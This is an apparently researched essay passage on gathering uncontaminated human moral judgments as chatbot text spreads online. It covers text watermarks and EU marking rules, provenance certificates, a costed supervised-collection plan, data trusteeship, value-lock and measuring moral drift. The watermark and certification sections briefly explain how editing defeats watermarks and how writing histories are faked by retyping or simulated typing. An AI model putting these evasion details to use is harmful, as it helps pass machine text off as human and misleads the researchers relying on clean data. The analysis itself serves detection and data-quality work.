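| What do 1,000 judgments cost? | 2: almost nothing | 1: about $3,000 | 0: about $150,000 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a low price can't make up for answers that a chatbot wrote. Which rows a setting has to pass should depend on the intended use. A test set that excludes AI-suggested answers needs a setting that scores 2 in the first two rows, and only the interviews do. The forum may be good enough for a rough picture of the reasons people give, and it covers far more dilemmas than any interviewer could.

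The paid survey is the worst of the three for moral data unless somebody supervises the people answering, though its price looks like a reasonable compromise. A better way to save money is to use forum replies for most dilemmas and interview 200 people about a few of the same ones, which would cost about $30,000. The margin of error for each dilemma would be about 7 percentage points, so the interviews could reveal a large bias in the forum's verdicts but not a small one. If the results differ, she will still have to work out whether AI or the forum's unusual membership is responsible.

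## Certifying new human writing when it is produced

Home interviews work because somebody can see where an answer comes from while the person is giving it. There are two ways to attempt this on a larger scale. AI companies can mark what their models write so that others can recognize it, or a collector can certify what people write by keeping a provenance record, which is evidence of who produced a text, when and with what tools. New writing that passes a check of this evidence is certified human text. Marking has advanced further because European law now requires it, but a collector of moral data mainly needs certification.

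### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. When several words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but anyone who knows pi can check the moves afterwards.

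In a simplified version, a model is equally likely to write "unfair" or "unjust". The key gives each word a number between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the higher number. Over many such choices, each word is still picked about half the time, so the writing doesn't change. But the numbers of the chosen words average 0.67, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. A detector with the key calculates this average. If its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, it will catch about 98 percent of marked texts that contain 50 such choices, but little more than a quarter of those that contain ten.

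Real watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that in OpenAI's tests, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. The man's reply about the father's house had 48 words, or roughly 65 tokens. Companies might not mark such a short text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the experts who drafted Europe's marking code set a threshold of 200 tokens after discussions with the major companies, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts.

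Editing quickly weakens the mark. If each number depends on a word and the four before it, changing one word spoils up to five numbers. Replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves only about 24 percent (0.75⁵) of the numbers intact. OpenAI's method may work differently, but its detection rate also fell steeply, to 17 percent, after a quarter of the words had changed.

### What European law requires

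Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their AI systems generate. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

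The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Enforcement has barely started, as Poland set up the first national enforcement office in October and officials are still writing the common technical standards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

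Companies have applied the law differently. Anthropic is marking text from its new models worldwide and adding the mark to older models over several months. OpenAI is marking eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, though business customers elsewhere can switch the mark on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". For now, only approved researchers and expert organizations can use OpenAI's detector. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), under which anyone who may come across the text should have a way to check it. A collector of moral data probably qualifies as a researcher and should apply for access.

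### Why unmarked text may still come from AI

Each company's detector finds only that company's mark, so the collector would need access to all of them. Even then she would miss text from before the duty began, ChatGPT text from outside the EU, and text from models that people run on their own computers, where they can switch the mark off. She would also miss most short replies and many edited ones.

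Suppose that 24 of every 100 replies are AI-written, that half of those carry a watermark, and that the detectors find 60 percent of the watermarks. She would remove about 7 replies, and about 17 of the remaining 93, or 18 percent, would still be AI-written. That is far above the 6.7 percent limit for the test set on family disputes.

A mark can also mislead her when the judgment is a person's own. The Commission's guidelines exempt grammar correction, light polishing and translation from the duty, but Anthropic marks Claude's translations because Claude chooses every word. If a woman writes her judgment in Polish and has Claude translate it, her reply will carry a mark even though the verdict and reasons are hers. The man who wrote up a chatbot's argument about wages in his own words would produce an unmarked reply. In *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026), Earp and three colleagues argue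 that even a flawless watermark might not track how much a person contributed intellectually. They are writing about academic publishing, but their argument applies at least as well to moral data.

### Certificates for people

The man's borrowed argument is a useful test for the second strategy, since a good certificate ought to expose it.

The simplest certificate is the author's own declaration. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. An author registers a title, signs a statement that a person wrote the text, and may then print the mark on the cover. Authors may use spelling and grammar checkers. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* announced a stricter rule for a blog about Apple computers: its author doesn't use AI, even for proofreading. The blog's articles now appear under an owl emoji and the words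 "No AI content", but any other site could copy this label.

A declaration proves that someone was willing to make a promise, and it gives readers grounds to complain if the promise was false. It has some value because it may make a careless writer think before signing. But the man could truthfully declare that he had written every word.

A signed provenance record is harder to forge. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and software companies use it mostly for images. The camera or program records how it made the file, computes a hash of the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

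The signature doesn't prove that the note is true. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. Websites also discard the records. When the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight platforms that October, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Text loses its record even more easily, because copying the words into a forum leaves the file behind. If the man's word processor had signed his reply, the record would correctly show that he typed it.

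Writing histories provide more evidence about how a text was written. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly's Authorship tool, launched in 2024, records which passages the writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. A long history full of false starts is good evidence that somebody composed the text. But people can retype a chatbot's answer from a phone, and some programs enter pasted text letter by letter, with pauses and typing mistakes. The man wouldn't need these tricks, because he composed his own sentences from the outline and his history would be genuine.

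*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person. A government office or another issuer checks each applicant and gives each person only one credential. When the holder visits a website, her device proves mathematically that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site receives a different pseudonym, so neither the sites nor the issuer can trace her activity, even if they work together.

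Giving each person a single credential would stop one program from filling in a survey a thousand times. It would also have limited the Zurich researchers on r/changemyview to one account each, instead of dozens. But a person with a credential can still paste in AI text or lend the credential to someone else. A company called World, which has made the largest attempt so far to issue such credentials, scans people's irises. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the scans it had collected in the country.

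Of these methods, only supervised writing would have changed the man's answer, because he couldn't have asked a chatbot for an outline. Even supervision in a room doesn't exclude text shaped by AI, and supervision over a webcam is much weaker. The accountancy body ACCA announced in December 2025 that it would end most remote exams the following March, because methods of cheating were improving faster than its safeguards.

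### Privacy, cost and exclusion

Certification can reveal more about writers than their text does. A writing history includes the sentences a writer deleted, which may be the most private ones if the text is about a family dispute, and typing rhythms can help identify the writer. Adler and colleagues' design reduces this risk for credentials. For writing histories, a collector can have a checker read each history, record the result and delete the history after a fixed period. Nobody could then repeat the check, but this seems an acceptable tradeoff for getting people to write candidly.

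Cost is a more serious objection to supervision than to the other methods. A blogger can display an owl for free but can't afford to hire a supervisor. If readers came to distrust everything without a certificate, people with little money would lose most. This is a good reason not to demand certificates from everyone who writes online, but a weaker objection to a single paid collection, where the collector pays for the supervision.

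Some people depend on AI to write at all. A recent immigrant may need translation, a person with dyslexia may dictate and have software tidy the result, and someone who can't speak may use a device that expands a few symbols into a sentence. Excluding their writing would bias the collection, particularly on questions about care and dependence.

The collector can meet part of this objection by letting people write in their own language, paying a human translator and keeping both versions. People who find writing hard can speak into a recorder. Others need a communication device. The Commission's guidelines exempt tools that only transform what a disabled person has expressed, on the grounds that such tools don't alter the meaning. The collector shouldn't assume this is true when people give moral reasons, so she should save what the person entered, read the finished sentence back and ask whether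 it is right. She can then label the statement as assisted, so that researchers who need text without any AI wording can exclude it.

These arrangements won't reach everyone, and a translator or helper may change the wording, for example by softening a harsh verdict. But the original words remain in the record, so a later researcher can look for changes.

### A specification for a certified moral collection

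The numbers in this specification are illustrative. It aims at 10,000 statements, each a verdict with reasons in about 200 words.

1. The collector invites adults at randomly chosen addresses until 2,500 have taken part, and pays for their time and travel. She checks identity documents so that nobody takes part twice, then stores the names separately from the statements.
2. She prepares 100 dilemmas, half of them from the gaps that her audit of the archive found. Each participant judges four, so each dilemma gets 100 statements. Nobody outside the team sees the dilemmas beforehand, and she replaces them often enough that early participants can't tip off later ones.
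3. Groups of 15 write for two hours on laptops that have no internet connection or AI software. They leave their phones and smart glasses outside, and a supervisor stays in the room.
4. For each statement she keeps the original wording, the date, the place, the supervisor's name and a list of any tools or helpers. She timestamps a hash of the file that day. After the writing, she asks whether the person had ever discussed a similar case with a chatbot. Asking earlier might change the answers.
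5. An outside organization sends in 30 people with instructions to smuggle in AI help. It also compares a sample of statements with the draft histories before she deletes them, and publishes every failure it finds.
6. Participants consent separately to the use of their words for testing models, for training models and for publication. They can withdraw later, but she warns them that this won't undo any training that has already happened. She also asks them to change names and details that could identify relatives.

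If the supervisors catch all 30 planted cheats, they probably miss less than 10 percent of cheats, since a team that missed 10 percent would catch all 30 only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). If one participant in 20 tried to cheat, at most about 0.5 percent of the statements would then contain AI help. Real cheats may be cleverer than planted ones, but 0.5 percent is well below the 6.7 percent limit.

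### What 10,000 statements would cost

| Item | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|
| Pay and travel, $50 per person | $125,000 |
| Recruitment, $30 per person | $75,000 |
| Rooms and supervisors, $20 per person | $50,000 |
| Laptops, transcription and translation, $20 per person | $50,000 |
| Outside checks | $50,000 |
| Storage for ten years | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** |

Each statement costs $40, compared with $150 for a home interview in the earlier example. This is cheaper because people travel to the supervisor and answer four questions each. But the collector gives up follow-up questions and misses some people who can't leave home.

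The collection would have 10,000 statements, while r/AmItheAsshole had over 7 million verdicts by April 2020. At $40 each, 7 million certified statements would cost $280 million. The 10,000 statements would contain about 2 million words, too few to teach a model much about how people argue.

The comparison is more favourable for testing a model. Fewer than one in ten of the forum's posts had at least 50 verdicts that blamed or cleared the poster, whereas every certified dilemma would have 100. A reason that 5 percent of people give would appear about five times per dilemma, and would be missing less than 1 percent of the time. If people split evenly on a verdict, the margin of error would still be about 10 percentage points. Google reportedly pays Reddit the same amount every two and a half days, so the price is small for an AI company.

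### Who would hold the collection

If one company owned the certified statements, its competitors and critics couldn't use them to check its models. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* discusses the same problem for text in general. Despite its title, the article is mostly about giving AI developers access to clean data, not about the rights of the people who wrote it.

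Its eight contributors, who work in law, mathematics and AI safety, doubt that existing law is enough. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that a company dominates its market and is abusing this position by withholding data without good justification. The company could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy, and the case could take years. Start-ups that depend on investors rarely want to spend their money on such a case.

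The article therefore suggests requiring holders of large clean datasets to share them, at prices based on reasonable costs, with anyone who can show a need. A "data trustee", perhaps an international organization, would store the surviving text from before 2022 and add any new text it could verify as clean. A global fund would collect a royalty whenever a company trained on the data, with lower or no fees for non-commercial research. Part of the money would go to the main contributors and the rest would pay for upkeep. The closest precedents are treaties under which users of plant genes share the benefits with the countries that supply them.

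The trustee wouldn't have to hand out copies. With federated learning, a developer sends a model to where the data is stored, trains it there and takes away only the model's updated weights. This protects privacy better than handing out copies, though a model can memorize passages and repeat them later.

Hackers could steal data from a central store, or somebody could quietly add AI text to it, and the trustee would have to stay solvent and politically independent for decades. The article describes an advantage in having public authorities build several competing datasets. Moral data adds another reason to do so, because a single trustee would also choose which dilemmas everyone's models had to answer.

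The proposed royalties also need a clearer rule about who counts as a contributor. For forum posts, the payment could easily go to Reddit rather than to the woman who asked about her father's house. A certified collection avoids this problem because the holder knows who wrote each statement and has already paid them.

University libraries or national archives in several countries could each hold a certified collection. AI companies could contribute to a common fund but shouldn't choose the questions or receive the statements reserved for testing. They would send their models to the library or archive, which would run the test on its own computers and publish the scores.

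## Keeping moral input current when the archive is fixed

At $40 each, certified statements can add only a little to the fixed stock of pre-chatbot text. Meanwhile, people's moral views change, which is called moral drift, and people face situations that nobody has judged before. A collector has to decide how long the old text can guide an AI system and how much new writing to buy.

The archive will probably remain usable for decades on many questions, but it is already off by several points on a few. How much that error matters depends on what she would use instead.

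### Four policies

She could use the archive alone. One argument for this is that the archive contains reasons as well as verdicts. A model that has learned from thousands of old threads why people value care and honesty can apply those reasons to an AI agent that none of the threads mention. The archive also contains hardly any AI-written text, and anyone can repeat a test on the same copy years later.

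One way to keep moral input current is to project the archive's trends forward. If acceptance of a practice rose steadily over the archive's last twenty years, the best guess for four years after it ends may well be higher than the last recorded figure. Principles can be projected too. People who gave the vote to one excluded group after another were applying the same principle more widely, and someone could ask who is still left out.

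One option is to keep the archive as a reference and add some text certified as human-written every year. The new text would cover new questions and show which old verdicts people no longer accept, while the archive would supply most of the reasons and the rare views. The main drawbacks are the cost of the new text and the small size of each year's sample.

Or she could take whatever people and machines are posting now and screen it with a good AI-text detector. These posts contain millions of judgments, including some about things that happened last week, and using them costs very little. If the detector catches nine in ten AI texts, the ones it misses may do less harm than relying on opinions that are four years old.

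### Value-lock

The best-known objection to relying on old text is the risk that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) calls "value-lock". Social movements deliberately change how people talk to draw attention to views that most people have ignored. A model trained on older text keeps reproducing the older, less inclusive understanding, and so do the products built on it.

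Black Lives Matter is one example. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote or updated articles about earlier shootings. A copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would therefore differ from a later one even in its account of events that both cover. The pre-chatbot archive includes that movement and #MeToo, but it won't include movements that begin later.

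Newer text only partly solves the problem. Bender and colleagues pointed out that news media often ignore peaceful protests, and that poorly documented movements may never reach the training text. They also doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough. This objection is weaker now that companies release new models several times a year, but someone still has to find text that expresses the new views and check that the model has learned them.

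Training on new text can also cause value-lock. Jarvis and colleagues argue that as models train on each other's output, already dominant views will crowd out the rarer language of people seeking change.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, provide a way to calculate how far a slow AI could hold people back. In their model, some set of norms suits current conditions best, and it changes over time. At each step a person moves a fraction w of the way towards those norms, and a fraction α towards an AI assistant's picture of the person's values. The assistant corrects its picture by a fraction λ of the error. If the best-suited norms move at a steady speed v, and we ignore random changes and differences between people, the equations imply that people end up behind by

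(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Suppose v is 1.5 points a year and w is 0.5. Without AI, people trail by 3 points. With α at 0.25 and an assistant that corrects half its error each year, they trail by 4.5 points. If the assistant corrects only a twentieth of its error each year, they trail by 18 points. An assistant that always relied on a fixed archive would correct none of its error (λ = 0), and the gap would keep growing.

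These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured w or α for real people. Tomašev and colleagues also don't claim that the best-suited norms are morally right. Still, the model shows why people might not notice the problem. It assumes that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a person and an assistant can fall behind together while the person remains satisfied.

### The archive as a baseline

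Value-lock is a reason not to treat text written before chatbots as the final authority, but collectors still need that text to find out how much chatbots have changed what people write.

Suppose 40 percent of old forum replies say the sister should share the house, and 47 percent of new ones do. The collector questions some of the forum's current members in a supervised room, and 42 percent say the same. About 2 points of the 7-point rise then reflect a change in the members' views, and the other 5 probably come from AI text. Without the old replies, the collector would know that the forum and the room differ, but not that the members' views had changed.

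*The Lock-in Hypothesis* gives a more formal reason to keep using evidence from outside the loop. In its mathematical model, one AI and a group of people all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each side treats the other's belief as independent evidence, so they count the same observation repeatedly. The group becomes confident in a false answer if the number of people, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each person and the weight each person gives the AI, is above 1. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough, though people may well give the AI less weight as the group grows.

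The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In a simulation with 100 artificial people, opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four questions, but the same small chatbot played every person. In real chat logs, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

### ProgressGym

The most ambitious attempt at projection so far is *ProgressGym*, an open software framework for studying moral change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022 to retrain two sizes of the language model Llama 3 separately for each century. This gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They asked each model thousands of questions about dilemmas, principles and worldviews, and summarized its values as 19 numbers.

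The framework has three tests. In each, an AI system goes through the centuries in order and learns from the stand-ins' preferences.

- **Follow** measures how closely the system matches the values of the century it has reached.
- **Predict** measures how closely it matches that century and later ones, with extra weight on the later ones.
- **Coevolve** also retrains the stand-in on the system's answers, to imitate a chatbot's influence on its users. It then measures how closely the stand-in matches later centuries.

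The simplest method retrained the system on each century's preferences. The alternative extrapolated those preferences and trained on the result. Suppose the stand-ins for three successive centuries prefer answer B, then B, then A, scored as −1, −1 and 1. A straight line through the last two scores gives 3 for the next century, which the software treats as a preference for A three times as strong. A curve through all three gives 11 for the century after that, which the software cuts to 5, so a single switch from B to A still becomes a nearly certain preference for A.

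This table gives the best score that each method achieved.

| Test (maximum score) | Retraining on the current century | Straight line, one century ahead | Curve, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow (8) | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Predict (45) | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve (45) | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation did not come first in Predict, the test designed to reward it. With one of the two training techniques, it beat simple retraining by 29.5 to 23.3, but simple retraining with the other technique beat both. Extrapolation came first only in Coevolve, and by very little. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory", which seems right.

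The stand-ins are also doubtful evidence about the past. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so these are not vintage models. Another language model cleaned the old documents and translated them into modern English, so many of them are AI-edited. The team also removed questions that referred to particular events or technologies, so the tests couldn't measure how a method handles a new kind of case. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new moral concepts are a basic difficulty for any method that extends old data.

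Qiu went on to lead *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Other researchers have tested whether current models can accurately describe how values have already changed, which they would need to do before anyone trusted their projections. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with World Values Survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. For most countries, the models' answers were fairly close to the latest survey results. But the survey that best matched a model's answers was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, depending on the model.

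The models also understated change. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model reproduced 45 to 68 percent of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction. Across the four models, that made 24 possible reversals to reproduce, and in four cases a model produced a sharp turn with at least half the real movement.

These results count against the mixed stream as well as projection. The models' training text almost certainly runs later than the surveys, yet the models reflect older opinions than the surveys do. Perhaps older writing outnumbers recent writing, in which case adding the latest posts to a huge collection will do little to update a model.

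### Whether a trend can justify a moral view

Suppose a reliable projection showed that by 2046 most people will think the sister must share her father's house. It isn't obvious that this gives her a reason to share it now.

There is a good argument for giving weight to the direction in which moral views are changing. If she expected a year of honest reflection to convince her that she owed her brother half, it would be odd to wait a year before accepting it. A trend might likewise be evidence of what reflection would convince a whole society of, if people are changing their views because they have learned new facts or listened to people they used to ignore. Opponents of slavery eventually persuaded most people with arguments that were already good when few accepted them.

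But percentages don't show why people changed their minds. Opinion also shifts because of propaganda or fashion, or as one generation replaces another. A projection made in 1925 would have favoured the sterilization campaigners, because more and more American states were passing the laws they wanted.

Two of the three tests in *ProgressGym* give higher scores for resembling later centuries, so later views count as better by definition here too. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as value-neutral because they don't decide in advance which direction progress takes.

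Projecting a principle is more promising because it produces an argument that people can examine. If a wife's unpaid nursing deserves recognition, so does a son's, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way. The sister can accept that or explain the difference. But the argument, not the trend, justifies the conclusion, and she could have found it in the archive without knowing which way opinion was moving. A steep trend is most useful for helping a collector decide which questions need new judgments first.

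### How fast moral opinion moves

Gallup's yearly poll on moral issues shows how much rates of drift can vary. The share of Americans who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, an average of 1.5 points a year, and then fell to 62 percent by May 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

A collector who extended that trend from 2022 would have predicted 77 percent for 2026, which is 15 points too high. Reusing the 2022 figure would have been 9 points too high. Projecting from 2010 to 2022 would have worked much better. Acceptance was 52 percent in 2010 and had been rising 1.3 points a year, which implies 68 percent for 2022. That is 3 points too low, whereas reusing the 2010 figure would have been 19 points too low.

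The national fall is also uneven across parties. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that since 2022 acceptance has fallen by 21 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, and has hardly changed among Democrats. Gallup points to conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes as an explanation. It's hard to see why chatbots would have changed Republicans' views so much and left Democrats' alone, but someone looking for AI-driven change could easily blame them, because ChatGPT came out between the polls of May 2022 and May 2023, when most of the national fall happened.

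American opinion on adultery has barely changed. The share of Americans who find it morally acceptable for married people to have an affair was 7 percent in 2001 and 8 percent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*. It was 7 percent in 2026, according to Catholic World Report's *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026* (2026). In a Pew poll covered in FOX 13 Seattle's *When it comes to morality, there’s one thing almost all Americans think* (2026), only 2 percent found affairs acceptable, while nine in ten called them wrong. The gap between the two pollsters' figures is larger than the change in Gallup's figures over 25 years.

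Moral opinion can change after a long stable period. Acceptance of birth control had been steady since 2012 and was 90 percent in 2025, but fell to 83 percent in 2026. Birth control was one of five behaviours, out of 20, whose acceptance fell by six to nine points that year, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.

Slow drift is also hard to measure. Each of these figures has a margin of error of up to 5 points, so the difference between two years has a margin of about 7. A drift of 1.5 points a year would take nearly five years to exceed that margin. Gallup also changed its wording, from "homosexual behavior" in 2001 to "gay or lesbian relations" by 2009, which may account for some of the rise.

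### When the archive becomes the less accurate source

If opinion moves d points a year, an archive that was accurate when it closed is off by d × t points after t years. The current stream has an error of its own, from the AI text in it. The archive becomes the less accurate source after

t = (error in the current stream) / d.

In the earlier example, AI text made up 24 percent of the collection and differed from human text by 30 points, which produced an error of 7.2 points. At a drift of 1.5 points a year, the archive is the better source for 7.2 / 1.5 = 4.8 years. For an archive that closed when ChatGPT came out, that period ends in September 2027.

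Screening out AI text greatly shortens the time before newer text is more accurate than the archive. If a detector leaves 1.1 percent AI text, the error falls to 0.33 points and that time falls to under three months. The table gives other illustrative cases, all with a 30-point gap between human and AI text.

| Current text | AI share left | Error | Break-even at 1.5 points a year | Break-even at 0.3 points a year |
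|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% AI, unscreened | 24% | 7.2 points | 4.8 years | 24 years |
| 24% AI, detector catches half | 13.8% | 4.1 points | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| 24% AI, detector catches 90% | 3.1% | 0.9 points | 7 months | 3 years |
| 10% AI, detector catches 90% | 1.1% | 0.33 points | Under 3 months | 13 months |

For a fast-moving question, the choice depends mainly on the detector's sensitivity, the number collectors know least about. For a slow-moving question like adultery, the archive could remain the better source for a very long time, but the choice would hardly matter because chatbots and people probably agree.

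Certified text has negligible AI error, but a sample of 100 statements on a dilemma is typically off by about 5 points by chance. For that dilemma alone, the sample is therefore no better than the archive until opinion has drifted by 5 points, which takes a little over three years.

Combining the archive with the new sample gives a more accurate estimate than using either alone. If the archive is off by b points and the new sample is typically off by s, the best weight for the new sample is b² / (b² + s²). After four years, b is 6 and s is 5, so the new sample should get 59 percent of the weight and the archive 41 percent. The combined figure is then typically off by 3.8 points. The collector will know b only roughly, but the lower error is a good argument for keeping the archive as a reference and adding to it.

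### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats what people think now as the correct answer, even if chatbots helped to change it. Suppose opinion has moved 6 points in four years, and chatbots caused 4 of them. As a measure of current beliefs, the archive is off by 6 points. For a developer who wants human judgment independent of earlier models, the archive is off by only 2 points, while even a perfectly clean sample of current opinion is off by 4. Nobody can yet measure how much of the change chatbots caused on a real question.

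The break-even calculation also needs an old figure to start from, so it is useful only for dilemmas with a close case in the archive. For the rest, which the gap audit identifies, the collector has to gather new judgments.

Current opinion may be the wrong target for moral guidance. Acceptance of gay relations rose for two decades and then fell, and these changes can't both have been improvements. An archive that ends in 2022 is inaccurate about American opinion in 2026, but it gives worse moral guidance only if people had good reasons to change their minds, which is a moral question that no survey can settle. A developer can at least use recent certified text when a model has to report what people think, and reasons from every period when it has to help someone decide what to do.

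### A schedule for refreshing the collection

How often a topic needs new judgments depends on the error the collector will accept. With a tolerance of 2 points and a drift of 1.5 points a year, she has to refresh it about every 16 months. An illustrative schedule for the whole collection might run:

1. **Every month,** put the same 100 dilemmas to the most popular chatbots and save the answers. This shows how far AI text currently departs from human text.
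2. **Every three months,** draw 50 recent dilemmas from forums and advice columns and search the archive for close cases.
3. **Every year,** have supervised participants judge 20 old dilemmas on fast-moving topics, using the same 20 each time, along with whatever new ones the searches have found. With 100 statements on each of the 20, this costs about $80,000. If opinion on all of them moves together, an average shift of about 3 points will stand out from chance.
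4. **Every five years,** do the same for topics that seem stable.
5. **Immediately,** collect new judgments when an event changes the facts, such as a court ruling or the launch of a new kind of AI agent.

A researcher who collects new statements should date them and store them beside the old ones. If she overwrites a verdict from 2015, she loses the baseline she would need to find out later what changed.

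Between refreshes, several signs suggest that a collection is going stale. The clearest is that verdicts on the repeated dilemmas have moved by more than the tolerance, either overall or within one large group. More of the current dilemmas may also have no close case in the archive. Judges may reach the old verdict for different reasons, or say more often that they need information the old post leaves out.

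Changes in language are easier to miss. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that fixed tests for hate speech, which developers often include in safety evaluations, become unreliable as the language of hate speech changes. A moral collection can fail in the same way if people start to describe a familiar wrong in words that its threads don't contain. A model may then still score well on the old dilemmas but do worse on new ones about the same wrong.

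Finally, the collector can use a method from Daryani and colleagues. She asks a model trained on her collection what people think about a range of issues, without naming a year, and finds the year whose survey results best match its answers. If the best match is 2019, the model is out of date, even if she added new text last month.
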